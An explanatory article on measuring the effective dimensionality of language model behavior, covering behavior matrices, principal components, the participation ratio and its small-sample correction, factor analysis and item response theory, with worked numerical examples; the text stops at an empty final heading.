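# Estimating the Effective Dimensionality of Language Model Behavior

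## What is being counted?

The effective dimensionality of language model behavior estimates how many independent directions of variation a set of behavioral measurements contains. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues or answers text a user gives it. Researchers measure these models on hundreds of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and on traits such as honesty or a tendency to flatter. The results overlap. For example, a model that does well on one mathematics test usually does well on another, so a hundred scores may contain far fewer than a hundred separate facts about it. Different ways of computing effective dimensionality can give different answers for the same data.

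Every estimate of effective dimensionality starts from a behavior matrix, a table in which each row is a thing under study and each column is a measurement. The choice of rows and columns determines what the estimate describes.

### Three kinds of behavior matrix

The most familiar kind of table has a row for each model and a column for each task. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), each entry is a model's score on a benchmark, from 0 to 100. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) uses 29 models and 27 tasks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses a much larger table of public scores, covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, so only 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3%) have scores. The scores also come from many different sources, and changing the testing software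 alone can move a score by more than five points.

Another kind of table describes a single model by pairing prompts with responses. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), each row is a piece of preceding text and each column is a possible continuation. Each entry is, roughly, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that continuation after that text. Two rows look alike when the model would continue both texts in the same way. The complete table would need a row for every possible text, so the researchers sampled up to 10,000 preceding texts and as many continuations.

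A table can also have roles as rows and features as columns, again for one model at a time. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They gave each of three models five different instructions for playing each role and asked it the same 240 questions under every instruction, for a total of 1,200 responses per role. A second model judged how fully each response took on the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the first model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text, over the responses that passed. Each role became a row and each internal number a column.

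That last table contains internal states that accompany behavior, and a direction in it may not affect what a user reads. Lu and colleagues tested whether their leading direction, which runs from fantastical characters to roles close to the model's default assistant manner, has such an effect. When they pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models took on other identities more readily.

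### From a table to a list of eigenvalues

A small invented example shows how a table turns into a count. Four models each have a score for arithmetic, coding and flattery.

| Model | Arithmetic | Coding | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 70 |

Every column has a mean of 50. The variance of a column is the average squared distance from its mean. For arithmetic, the distances are −30, −10, 10 and 30. Their squares are 900, 100, 100 and 900, so the variance is 500. Coding has the same variance, and flattery has a variance of 400.

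Correlation measures how far two columns rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 to 1. To get it, multiply the two distances for each model, average the products, and divide by the square root of the product of the two variances. For arithmetic and coding the products are 900, −100, −100 and 900. They average 400, and 400 divided by 500 is 0.8. For flattery with either of the other columns the products cancel, and the correlation is 0. Written out as a grid, the correlations are:

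| | Arithmetic | Coding | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Flattery | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each model can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per behavior, after every column is rescaled to a variance of 1 so that behaviors with a wider range of scores don't count for more. The first principal component is the direction along which the points spread out most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The variance along each direction is its eigenvalue. Algebraically, a principal component is a set of weights that, when multiplied by the correlation grid, are all scaled by the same factor, and that factor is the eigenvalue. Equal weights on arithmetic and coding, (1, 1, 0), become (1.8, 1.8, 0), so that direction has an eigenvalue of 1.8. Flattery alone has an eigenvalue of 1, and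 the contrast between arithmetic and coding, (1, −1, 0), has an eigenvalue of 0.2.

The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues in descending order, here 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2. These add up to 3 because each of the three columns has a variance of 1. General skill at arithmetic and coding therefore accounts for 60% of the variation among these models, flattery for 33%, and the difference between arithmetic and coding skill for about 7%.

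The number of dimensions in the table depends on how much of the variance an analyst wants to keep. Keeping 90% takes two dimensions, and keeping 95% takes three. If coding had risen in perfect step with arithmetic, the spectrum would have been 2, 1 and 0, and the count could not have exceeded two. Real spectra rarely fall exactly to zero, so researchers have devised several rules for reducing a spectrum to one number, including the participation ratio and the tests that factor analysts use. With only four models, the table can have at most three dimensions, however many behaviors researchers add.

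### Between models and within one model

The invented table shows only how models differ from one another. Suppose a laboratory makes a thousand exact copies of one capable model, which can write a sonnet, repair a program, play a ghost and do much else. In a table of copies by tasks, every row is the same, so every column has zero variance and there are no directions of difference to count. The between-model dimensionality is zero, but each copy's behavioral repertoire, the range of behaviors it shows across the situations it can be put in, is as wide as the original model's.

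The reverse can happen too. If each of a hundred programs returns its own fixed answer to every prompt, the programs have no within-model dimensionality, but their answers could still differ from one another along dozens of directions.

A models-by-tasks table therefore yields a between-model number, and the prompts-by-responses and roles-by-features tables yield within-model numbers. Neither kind can be calculated from the other. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers per model largely determine its scores across all 133 benchmarks. Language models may still have more than two abilities, because an ability that every model in the group has to the same degree adds nothing to the variance, and the method cannot detect it. For example, in *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios about honesty, safety and related conduct, and excluded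 27 scenarios from their analysis because all 24 models had received identical scores on them.

Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, to cover 70% of the variance among roles. These counts describe variation among the characters one model can play and don't measure how much models differ from each other.

### Straight directions and curved ones

Principal components are straight directions, so the linear dimension of a dataset can exceed its intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the data lie. Suppose points are spaced evenly around a circle, and we record the horizontal and vertical position of each. The two coordinates have equal variance and no correlation, so the two eigenvalues are equal, and dropping either direction loses half the variance. The linear dimension is therefore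 two, but the intrinsic dimension is one, because the angle around the circle is enough to locate any point.

The invented table contains a curve of this sort. Flattery has no correlation with arithmetic, but it is high for the weakest model, low for the middle two and high again for the strongest. If A to D were four sizes of one design, a single variable, size, would locate every model, although the linear count is two or three. (Four points are far too few to tell such a curve from an accident.)

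Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, call the linear count the "embedding dimension". They point out that a flat ring needs two linear dimensions and a warped ring needs three or more, though both have an intrinsic dimension of one. Their review gives an example from mice, where the joint activity of the brain cells that track head direction forms a ring, and position on the ring matches the direction of the head. The ring twists through the space of possible activity, so its linear dimension is much larger than one.

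*Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) argues that a linear method gives an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension. A low linear count is therefore good evidence that the data are simple, but a high count may only mean that they are curved. This assumes that the analyst keeps all the structured variance. If the data lie on a flat sheet much longer than it is wide, keeping only 90% of the variance may give a count of one dimension instead of two. Methods that estimate intrinsic dimension directly use the distances between neighboring points and are more sensitive to noise than principal component analysis.

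### Where the idea comes from

The between-model question comes from mental testing. Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, compared the rankings of pupils at a preparatory school in four school subjects, music, and telling musical tones apart. Every correlation was positive. Classics correlated 0.83 with French and 0.70 with mathematics. Music correlated 0.63 with classics but only 0.40 with telling tones apart, the skill one might expect to be closest to it. Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw, in different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function", and left the psychological nature of that function open. Even closely related subjects had something of their own, since Spearman calculated that what two Latin exercises had in common overlapped by only 74% with what two French exercises had in common.

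These correlations describe differences between pupils, as between-model measurements do for models. Burnell and colleagues applied the same approach to language models.

The within-model question has a closer precedent in neuroscience. The recorded activity of a thousand neurons at one moment is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, but a few variables may be enough to describe what the animal is doing. For instance, millions of cells in the motor cortex interact to control a handful of muscles. According to Jazayeri and Ostojic, neuroscientists commonly estimate dimensionality by counting the principal components needed to explain a given share of the variance, often 80%.

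*Dimensionality and Dynamics in the Behavior of C. elegans* (Stephens, Johnson-Kerner and colleagues, 2008) applies the same method to the behavior of a small worm. The researchers filmed nine worms crawling freely on a plate, took about 60,000 images, and described the worm's shape in each image by 100 angles along its body. Four directions in this 100-dimensional space accounted for over 95% of the variance. Each direction is a body shape, called an eigenworm, and adding the four together in varying amounts reproduces nearly any posture the worm adopts. The same four accounted for about 95% of the variance when strong pulses of heat drove the worms into escape movements.

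The worm also provides a natural example of the circle. As a wave of bending travels along its body, the amounts of the first two eigenworms trace out a ring, so one angle can replace two linear dimensions. How fast that angle changes predicts how fast the worm crawls. The directions therefore carry information about the worm's movement, even though the calculation didn't use its position on the plate.

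Two qualifications apply when repeating this exercise with language models. First, the figure of four dimensions is for the worms' posture. Greg Stephens reports in *Unifying theories in high-dimensional biophysics* that a good description of their movement, the way posture changes over time, needs seven. Second, the count depends on how researchers record the behavior. When Stephens, Osborne and Bialek (2010), in *Searching for simplicity*, used the raw pixels of the worm images instead of the angles, the variance of the same behavior spread over hundreds of dimensions. We should likewise expect the count for a language model to differ if one researcher records its behavior as scores and another as text.

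### Why anyone wants the number

One reason to estimate dimensionality is to reduce the cost of testing. If a few directions account for most of the differences between models, a few well-chosen tests should predict the results of the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that scores on five benchmarks predict the rest of a model's public scores with a median error of 3.93 points. They caution that a predictable benchmark can still be worth running, because it can show where a model fails or whether it had already seen the test questions.

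The number of directions also affects how models should be compared. If models differed along only one direction, a single score would capture all the differences between them. Burnell and colleagues found three directions, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and the basic prediction of text. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50). Both correlations are quite uncertain because they are based on only 29 models, but a single overall score would have hidden this trade-off.

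For safety, evaluators need to know how well a good result on one test predicts results on tests nobody ran. The evidence is mixed. Petrova and Burden grouped their scenarios into 37 behaviors and found that the first component explained 60.2% of the variance across models. They suggested that future evaluations might use fewer behaviors to represent the rest. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) examined OpenAI's own models on a range of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The average correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107. The first component explained 28.2% of the variance, more than the 15.3% to 20.8% expected by chance but far too little for one test to replace another.

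The two groups of models and tests differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Petrova and Burden used one scoring scheme and one judge on models from nine providers, some much weaker than others. Jagadeesh and colleagues pooled public and internal evaluations and applied them to a single company's models. In the more unified results, self-preservation was the only one of the 37 behaviors with a slightly negative link to the first component (−0.113). An evaluator who used a few measures as proxies for general good conduct would therefore learn almost nothing about self-preservation.

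## How does the participation ratio measure dimension?

The participation ratio reduces a spectrum to one number, and the analyst does not have to choose a cut-off first. It is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

For eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, the sum is 6 and its square is 36. The squares of the eigenvalues are 16, 1 and 1, which add up to 18. Dividing 36 by 18 gives a participation ratio of 2. The data vary in three directions, but the ratio is below 3 because the variance is spread unevenly among them.

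If all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, the participation ratio equals the number of them. Adding a tiny eigenvalue barely changes the ratio but raises the rank (the number of eigenvalues above zero) by one. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason the ratio has become a popular measure of dimension.

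The participation ratio is also the inverse of the probability that two units of variance picked at random lie along the same direction. In the example, the three directions hold 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of the variance, so this probability is 4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36, or 1/2. The ratio is therefore 2, the same as for two equal directions.

### Other ways to summarize a spectrum

The effective rank uses the same shares. It is the exponential of their Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the variance is spread. The entropy is the sum of each share times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. For shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the entropy is 0.868, so the effective rank is 2.4.

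The participation ratio and the effective rank belong to a family of measures computed by raising each component's share of the variance to a power q, adding the results, and raising that sum to the power 1/(1 − q). Setting q to 2 gives the participation ratio, letting q approach 1 gives the effective rank, and setting q to 0 gives the rank. The higher q is, the more the largest shares dominate. Counting the components needed for 90% of the variance differs from these measures because it depends on a threshold.

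| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 1.8, 1.0, 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Ten equal values | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| One of 50, fifty of 1 | 3.9 | 14.1 | 41 |

The second row is the spectrum of the invented table of arithmetic, coding and flattery. The disagreement is widest in the last row, where the first direction holds half of the variance but, after squaring, contributes 2,500 of the 2,550 in the denominator. The participation ratio is therefore close to 4, even though the other half is spread over fifty directions.

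Chun and colleagues cite a finding that the first components, up to the number the participation ratio indicates, typically explain 70–80% of the variance. This pattern describes the data researchers have tended to study, and it doesn't hold for all data. In the last row of the table, the first four components explain only 53%.

We can also calculate the ratio directly from correlations. For N behaviors rescaled to equal variance, it equals N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r²), where r² is the average squared correlation between two different behaviors. Negative correlations lower the ratio as much as positive ones. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, show that if every pair of variables has the same correlation ρ, the ratio can never exceed 1/ρ², however many variables researchers add. This limit is 100 for a correlation of 0.1, about 11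 for 0.3, and 4 for 0.5. If the variables instead form several separate groups, with correlations only inside each group, the limit is multiplied by the number of groups.

### Brain activity with and without a stimulus

Mazzucato and colleagues used the ratio to compare two states of the taste cortex in alert rats. They recorded groups of three to nine neurons between trials and in the five seconds after a sweet, salty, sour or bitter liquid reached the rat's mouth. A statistical model divided each recording into stretches of steady firing, and each neuron's firing rate in each stretch became an entry in the table.

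The ratio averaged 2.6 between trials and 2.0 after a taste. It also grew by only 0.13 per added neuron after a taste, compared with 0.26 between trials. Fewer trials lower the ratio, and the researchers had only 7 to 11 trials for each taste but 73 to 129 trials of ongoing activity per session, so these raw figures are not a fair comparison. The difference remained when they matched the number and length of the trials. In their simulated network, a stimulus mostly confined activity to the clusters of neurons that respond to it, whereas ongoing activity moved among many more clusters.

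The absolute values are less reliable than the difference between conditions. When the researchers measured firing in fixed 200-millisecond bins, the ratio grew about twice as fast with each added neuron. Longer bins produced stronger correlations and lower ratios. The ratio still grew faster for ongoing activity at every bin length they tried, from 10 milliseconds to 5 seconds. For language models too, a comparison of two conditions measured in the same way is probably more reliable than either number alone.

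### A spectrum with no natural cut-off

In 2019 Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues reported on a much larger recording, of 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice viewing nearly 3,000 natural images. According to the Simons Foundation's *Power Law Discovery May Explain Why You Can See the Forest* (2019), the variance of the nth component was proportional to 1/n, so the tenth component had a tenth of the variance of the first. The activity was neither low-dimensional nor completely uncorrelated.

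Such a spectrum has no point at which the important directions end. The answer depends on how many components the recording can reveal, as a calculation for an exact 1/n spectrum shows:

| Components available | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 40 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 180 | 473 |
| 10,000 | 58 | 740 | 3,758 |

None of these columns levels off. The participation ratio grows most slowly because the largest eigenvalues dominate it, so it can look almost level while it is still growing.

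Stringer and colleagues interpreted the 1/n pattern as a compromise. A flatter spectrum would let the neurons carry more information, but if the variance fell off more slowly than 1/n, two similar images could produce very different activity.

Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, dispute the pattern itself. Stringer's group had shown each image twice and measured how much variance the two presentations shared along each component. This removes much of the noise, but noise can still tilt the components away from the true directions. Pospisil and Pillow simulated data that matched the mouse recordings and had a known spectrum. On these data, the Stringer group's method made the spectrum's decline look too gentle, while their own method recovered the true decline.

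In the reanalysis of the real recordings, the spectrum fell slowly at first, then about 20% more steeply than the earlier estimate. Ten components accounted for about 30% of the variation. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), concludes that the activity is substantially lower-dimensional than the earlier work suggested. The steepness of the tail matters because if it falls faster than 1/n, the participation ratio approaches a limit as researchers add components.

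The simulations make the revision convincing. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* does report a decline close to 1/n in monkeys, but it uses the older method on only 166 neurons.

### Why small samples make the ratio too low

Independent variables show some correlation by chance in any finite sample. With T samples, the squared correlation between two independent variables averages about 1/T. Putting this into the correlation formula gives a participation ratio of about NT/(N + T) for N independent variables of equal variance.

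Suppose a researcher tests 24 models on 100 unrelated behaviors. The expected participation ratio is (24 × 100)/(24 + 100), or about 19. This is the null baseline for a table of that shape, the ratio expected when the behaviors share no structure. A ratio of 19 would therefore not show that the 100 behaviors reduce to 19 dimensions, because the sample size alone could explain it.

Measuring more behaviors hardly raises the estimate. A thousand independent behaviors measured on the same 24 models give an estimate of only about 23. The researcher would need 900 models to raise the estimate for the original hundred behaviors to 90.

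Chun and colleagues derive a more general rule for a table with P rows and Q columns, which they treat as a random sample from an unlimited table:

1/(observed ratio) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true ratio)

The rule is an approximation for large tables whose rows and columns vary by similar amounts. For 24 models and 100 behaviors it gives the following values:

| True ratio | Expected observed ratio |
|---|---|
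| 10 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 16.2 |
| Unlimited | 19.4 |

The participation ratios for 50 or more dimensions all fall between 14 and 19, so a table of this size can be used to distinguish a few dimensions from many, but not 50 from 500.

### How the 2025 estimator corrects the bias

To make the correction easier to follow, we first assume that every column has a true mean of zero. The denominator of the participation ratio is then an average over rectangles in the table. Two models and two behaviors define each rectangle, and we multiply the four entries where they meet. These products average zero if the behaviors are independent, and are positive on average if two models that are alike on one behavior also tend to be alike on others. The numerator is a similar average, but of the product of two squared entries.

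The usual calculation also includes rectangles that have collapsed. When it pairs a model with itself, the product contains only squares and can't be negative. This happens for one pair in 24 in a table of 24 models, and the proportion would shrink toward zero as more models were added. Pairing a behavior with itself has the same effect for one pair in 100. For independent behaviors with a variance of 1, the true rectangles contribute nothing to the denominator, and the collapsed ones contribute about 1/24 + 1/100. The numerator is about 1, and dividing it by this sum gives the misleading 19.

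Chun and colleagues leave out the collapsed rectangles by averaging both the numerator and the denominator only over pairs of different rows and different columns. If the rows and columns are independent random draws, each average is correct in expectation.

In practice the column means are unknown, and subtracting a mean calculated from the same rows makes the centered rows depend on one another. Chun and colleagues therefore expand the numerator and the denominator into products that involve up to four rows and require the rows in each product to be distinct, so the estimator needs at least four rows. They then divide the corrected numerator by the corrected denominator. The ratio of two unbiased estimates is still slightly biased, but this bias is usually small unless the table is small.

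When behaviors are nearly independent, the corrected denominator is close to zero, and chance can make it even smaller or negative. A corrected estimate from a few dozen models may then be very large or meaningless, so it would be sensible to report how much the estimate changes when different models are left out.

Researchers can correct for the sampling of rows, columns, or both, depending on what they want to know. If the 100 behaviors are the complete list of interest, only the models are a sample, and the true ratio for independent behaviors is 100. If the behaviors are also a sample, drawn from an infinite set of similar ones, the true ratio is infinite. The uncorrected estimate is about 19 in both cases.

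Measurement noise raises the ratio, whereas a small sample lowers it, because independent errors add variance in every direction and flatten the spectrum. To remove this effect, Chun and colleagues use two complete runs of the same measurements. Wherever the formula multiplies two entries from one column, they take one entry from the first run and the other from the second. Errors that are independent between the runs then average out. For a language model, this method would remove the effect of randomness in sampled answers but not of a grader's consistent mistakes, which recur in both runs.

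### How well the correction works

Chun and colleagues first tried the estimator on artificial data with exactly 50 dimensions, plus noise. They varied the number of rows while keeping 100 columns, then varied the number of columns while keeping 200 rows. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sizes, with a very small bias in the smallest tables. The uncorrected estimates were much further off.

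The researchers then used four sets of brain recordings, from mice, macaques and humans viewing natural images. Nobody knows the true dimension of these data, so they checked whether the estimate stayed the same when they discarded part of each dataset. The fully corrected version changed least. The version that corrected only for rows was stable when they removed images but not when they removed neurons, and the version that corrected only for columns showed the reverse. Stability doesn't prove that an estimate is right, and the artificial data are better evidence of accuracy.

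The last test used Llama 3, a language model from Meta. The researchers gave it 483 sentences in each of nine languages and recorded 4,096 internal numbers at the end of each sentence. The table included every column of internal numbers, so correcting for the rows of sentences alone worked as well as correcting for both. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low at each stage of the model's processing, but it still showed dimension rising toward the middle stages and then falling. The test measured internal states within one model, not visible behavior.

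Tables of benchmark scores fit the assumptions less well. The correction treats models as independent draws, but several versions from one company are closer to repeated measurements of the same thing. The estimator can handle missing entries if the gaps are unrelated to the models and tests. The many gaps in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's public table are unlikely to meet that condition, because companies largely choose which scores to publish. Chun and colleagues show how to reweight an unrepresentative sample, but their method requires knowing what a representative one would look like.

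### Centering and rescaling

The preparation of the table can change the ratio as much as the choice of formula does. The invented table of four models gives five different answers:

| Treatment of the invented table | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Raw scores, no centering | 1.16 |
| Subtract each model's own average | 1.34 |
| Subtract each behavior's average | 2.00 |
| Subtract each behavior's average and rescale to equal variance | 2.10 |
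| Subtract each behavior's average, with arithmetic scored out of 1,000 | 1.02 |

Without centering, the largest direction mostly reflects the average score of 50 that every behavior shares, rather than how the models differ. Subtracting each behavior's average removes that shared level, so it is the natural choice for measuring between-model dimensionality. Subtracting each model's own average instead isolates that model's relative strengths and weaknesses. Chun and colleagues make the same distinction for neurons and stimuli, and note that the two kinds of centering generally give different dimensions.

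The last row shows why units matter. Multiplying the arithmetic scores by ten doesn't change the models, but arithmetic then accounts for nearly all of the variance, and the ratio falls almost to 1. Unequal variances lower the ratio even when the variables are uncorrelated. Mazzucato and colleagues' formula implies that the ratio for many independent variables is only half the number of variables when the standard deviation of their variances equals the mean variance.

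Rescaling every column to a variance of 1 solves the problem of units, but it gives all columns the same weight, even if their variation is meaningless. If every model scores between 98 and 99 on an easy test, the differences may be mostly noise, and rescaling makes them count as much as a forty-point spread on a hard test. When all the scores share a meaningful scale, leaving the variances alone may be better. Otherwise rescaling is usually necessary, and it is best to start by removing tests on which the models barely differ.

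## How do factor analysis and latent trait models choose a number?

Factor analysis separates variance that measurements share from variance unique to each one, while the participation ratio treats both alike. It explains the correlations in a behavior matrix with a few factors, which are unobserved variables that each affect several measurements, and treats the remaining variance in each measurement as unique to it. The dimension is the smallest number of factors that reproduces the correlations closely enough, and analysts have several competing rules for deciding what is close enough.

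### Shared and unique variance

A loading is the strength of the link between one measurement and one factor. If the factors are uncorrelated and every measurement has a variance of 1, the correlation between two measurements is the product of their loadings, summed over the factors. For a whole table, this gives the common factor model:

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

R is the grid of correlations. Λ is the table of loadings, with a row for each measurement and a column for each factor, and Λᵀ is its transpose, with rows and columns exchanged. Ψ holds each measurement's unique variance, which includes random error and any real ability that no other measurement in the table captures. Ψ is zero off the diagonal, so it adds nothing to the correlations between measurements.

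Suppose one factor affects three tests, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The correlations between the tests are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. The factor's share of the variance in each test is the squared loading, which gives 81%, 64% and 25%, and the rest is unique variance.

These data have one factor by construction, but their principal components have eigenvalues of 2.06, 0.66 and 0.28. The participation ratio is 1.9, and it takes two components to cover 90% of the variance. Both counts exceed one because principal component analysis mixes the unique variance in with the shared variance. If we replace the ones on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with the shared variances (0.81, 0.64 and 0.25), the eigenvalues become 1.7, 0 and 0. With real data nobody knows the shared variances in advance, so the usual methods estimate them together with the loadings.

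Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this separation suits language models because a benchmark score depends partly on quirks such as the wording of its instructions. Evidence that it works better in practice is weaker. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, applied both factor analysis and principal component analysis to 60 models' scores on 44 tasks, then compared the results with Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The average factor score correlated at 0.73 with the Arena ranking, compared with 0.28 for the average component score. However, only 13 models appeared in both datasets, and a plain average of the task scores correlated better than either, at about 0.86.

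### Counting eigenvalues

The simplest rule is to keep every component that accounts for more variance than a single measurement, which means an eigenvalue above 1. This rule tends to keep too many components, because unrelated measurements have true eigenvalues of exactly 1, but chance correlations in a finite sample push some above 1 and others below. In a table of 60 models and 44 unrelated tasks, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1.

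Maimon and colleagues used this rule, along with a requirement to cover 85% of the variance, and kept eight factors. The figure of 18 doesn't apply directly to their data, because a strong first factor leaves less variance for the rest, but some of the eight still look weak. The strongest loading on the factor they named social and ethical judgment is 0.38, so it explains only 14% of the variance in the task most closely tied to it. Removing 30% of the models changed the eight factors little, but a stable solution can still contain too many factors.

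Parallel analysis replaces the fixed cut-off of 1 with the eigenvalues that chance produces in a table of the same shape:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real correlation grid.
2. Fill a table of the same size with unrelated random numbers and calculate its eigenvalues. Some analysts shuffle each column of the real table instead, which keeps the scores but breaks the links between columns.
3. Repeat this many times, often 1,000, and find the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue, the second largest, and so on.
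4. Starting from the largest, keep each factor whose real eigenvalue exceeds the random one of the same rank, and stop at the first that doesn't.

For a large table of unrelated measurements, the largest eigenvalue expected by chance is roughly (1 + √(columns ÷ rows))². The values below are for the shapes of five real tables of language model results.

| Models (rows) | Measurements (columns) | Largest eigenvalue from chance |
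|---|---|---|
| 4,395 | 19 | 1.1 |
| 134 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 44 | 3.4 |
| 81 | 398 | 10.3 |
| 29 | 428 | 23.4 |

Parallel analysis can keep too few factors or too many. It can miss real but smaller factors when a very strong first factor takes up much of the total variance and pushes their eigenvalues below the random ones. With a very large sample, the random eigenvalues are so low that even trivial factors pass. Kearns applied the method to 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks and found five factors, or six after removing the effect of model size. At that sample size, passing the test is weak evidence that a factor is large enough to matter.

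### Other rules for the number of factors

In Velicer's partial-correlation test, the analyst removes principal components one at a time, starting with the first. After each removal, the analyst calculates the correlations that remain between the measurements and averages their squares. The analyst then picks the number of components that gives the lowest average. The average falls while the removed components carry shared variance and rises once they start to carry variance unique to single measurements. In the example of three tests, the average is 0.29 at the start, 0.27 after removing one component and 1 after removing two, so Velicer's test correctly picks one factor. It tends to pick too few factors when factors have low loadings or affect only a few measurements.

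Exploratory graph analysis represents each measurement as a point in a network and joins two points if their measurements remain correlated after the analyst controls for all the others. An algorithm then groups closely connected points into clusters, and the number of clusters is the estimated number of dimensions. The method works well with strongly correlated factors if the sample is large. In small samples it may miss real links, and it can over-count dimensions when a few near-duplicate questions form their own cluster.

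Fit indices measure how well a given number of factors reproduces the correlations. The analyst adds factors until the fit is acceptable. Three indices are common:

- The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the factors imply.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) also measures misfit, but adjusts for how many parameters the analyst used.
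- The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over assuming that nothing is correlated, and its maximum is 1.

According to Kearns, an excellent fit usually means a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA and SRMR of at most 0.06. Burnell and colleagues' three-factor analysis of 29 models fit much worse, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Adding factors until every index looks good tends to produce too many factors, because real data never match a simple formula exactly.

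Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied several of these rules to 134 models and eight safety benchmarks. Three factors gave a CFI of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for two. The RMSEA never met its standard, which is a known problem when there are few measurements. Eight benchmarks have only 28 correlations between them, and three factors have 21 free loadings to fit them. Parallel analysis gave three factors when based on the common factor model and two when based on principal components. When the researchers shuffled answers to 5,055 individual questions instead of using the eight benchmark scores, the count rose to 22. They treat 22 as an upper limit, because shuffling over-counts when there are far fewer models than questions. The only result they consider robust is that there are at least two factors.

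### Rotation

Many different tables of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well. An analyst can turn the axes that represent the factors, as one might turn the grid on a map without moving the towns. An invented example with four tests and two factors shows the effect of a 45-degree turn:

| Test | Factor 1 before | Factor 2 before | Factor 1 after | Factor 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
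| Vocabulary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Reading | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Algebra | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Geometry | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

Before the rotation, an analyst would probably name the factors "general ability" and "words versus numbers". Afterwards, the obvious names are "verbal ability" and "mathematical ability". Both versions imply a correlation of 0.65 between vocabulary and reading and 0.33 between vocabulary and algebra, so they fit the data equally well. Analysts usually prefer the second kind because each test loads highly on only one factor, which makes the factors easier to describe.

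Both versions have two factors and the same total shared variance, but rotation lowers the first factor's share of that variance from 75% to 50%. A claim that one factor dominates therefore depends on the rotation.

Some rotations also let the factors correlate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one of these, and two of their three factors correlated at 0.65, which they named refusal strictness and contextual harm. An analyst could describe the same results with a broad factor behind both. The researchers caution that their factor names summarize the loadings and are not necessarily validated traits.

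### Item response theory

A benchmark score averages the answers to many questions, or items. Item response theory works with the individual answers. Its two-parameter formula gives the probability that a model passes an item:

P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. For an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 1 passes 88% of the time and a model with an ability of −1 passes 12%. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%.

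Items with high discrimination get more weight in the ability estimate. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can therefore have different estimated abilities.

The formula has only one trait, so a model with greater ability must have a better chance on every item with positive discrimination, as *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes. If one model is reliably better at law questions and another at chemistry questions, a single trait can't describe both. With two traits, the formula becomes:

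P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

Each item now has two discriminations, which act like loadings and can be rotated in the same way. The parameter d measures how easy the item is. A high ability on one trait can make up for a low ability on the other. On an item with two equal discriminations, a model with abilities of 2 and −1 has the same chance of answering correctly as one with abilities of 0 and 1. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognizing a person, where a good ear for voices can compensate for a poor memory for faces.

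### Testing for more than one trait

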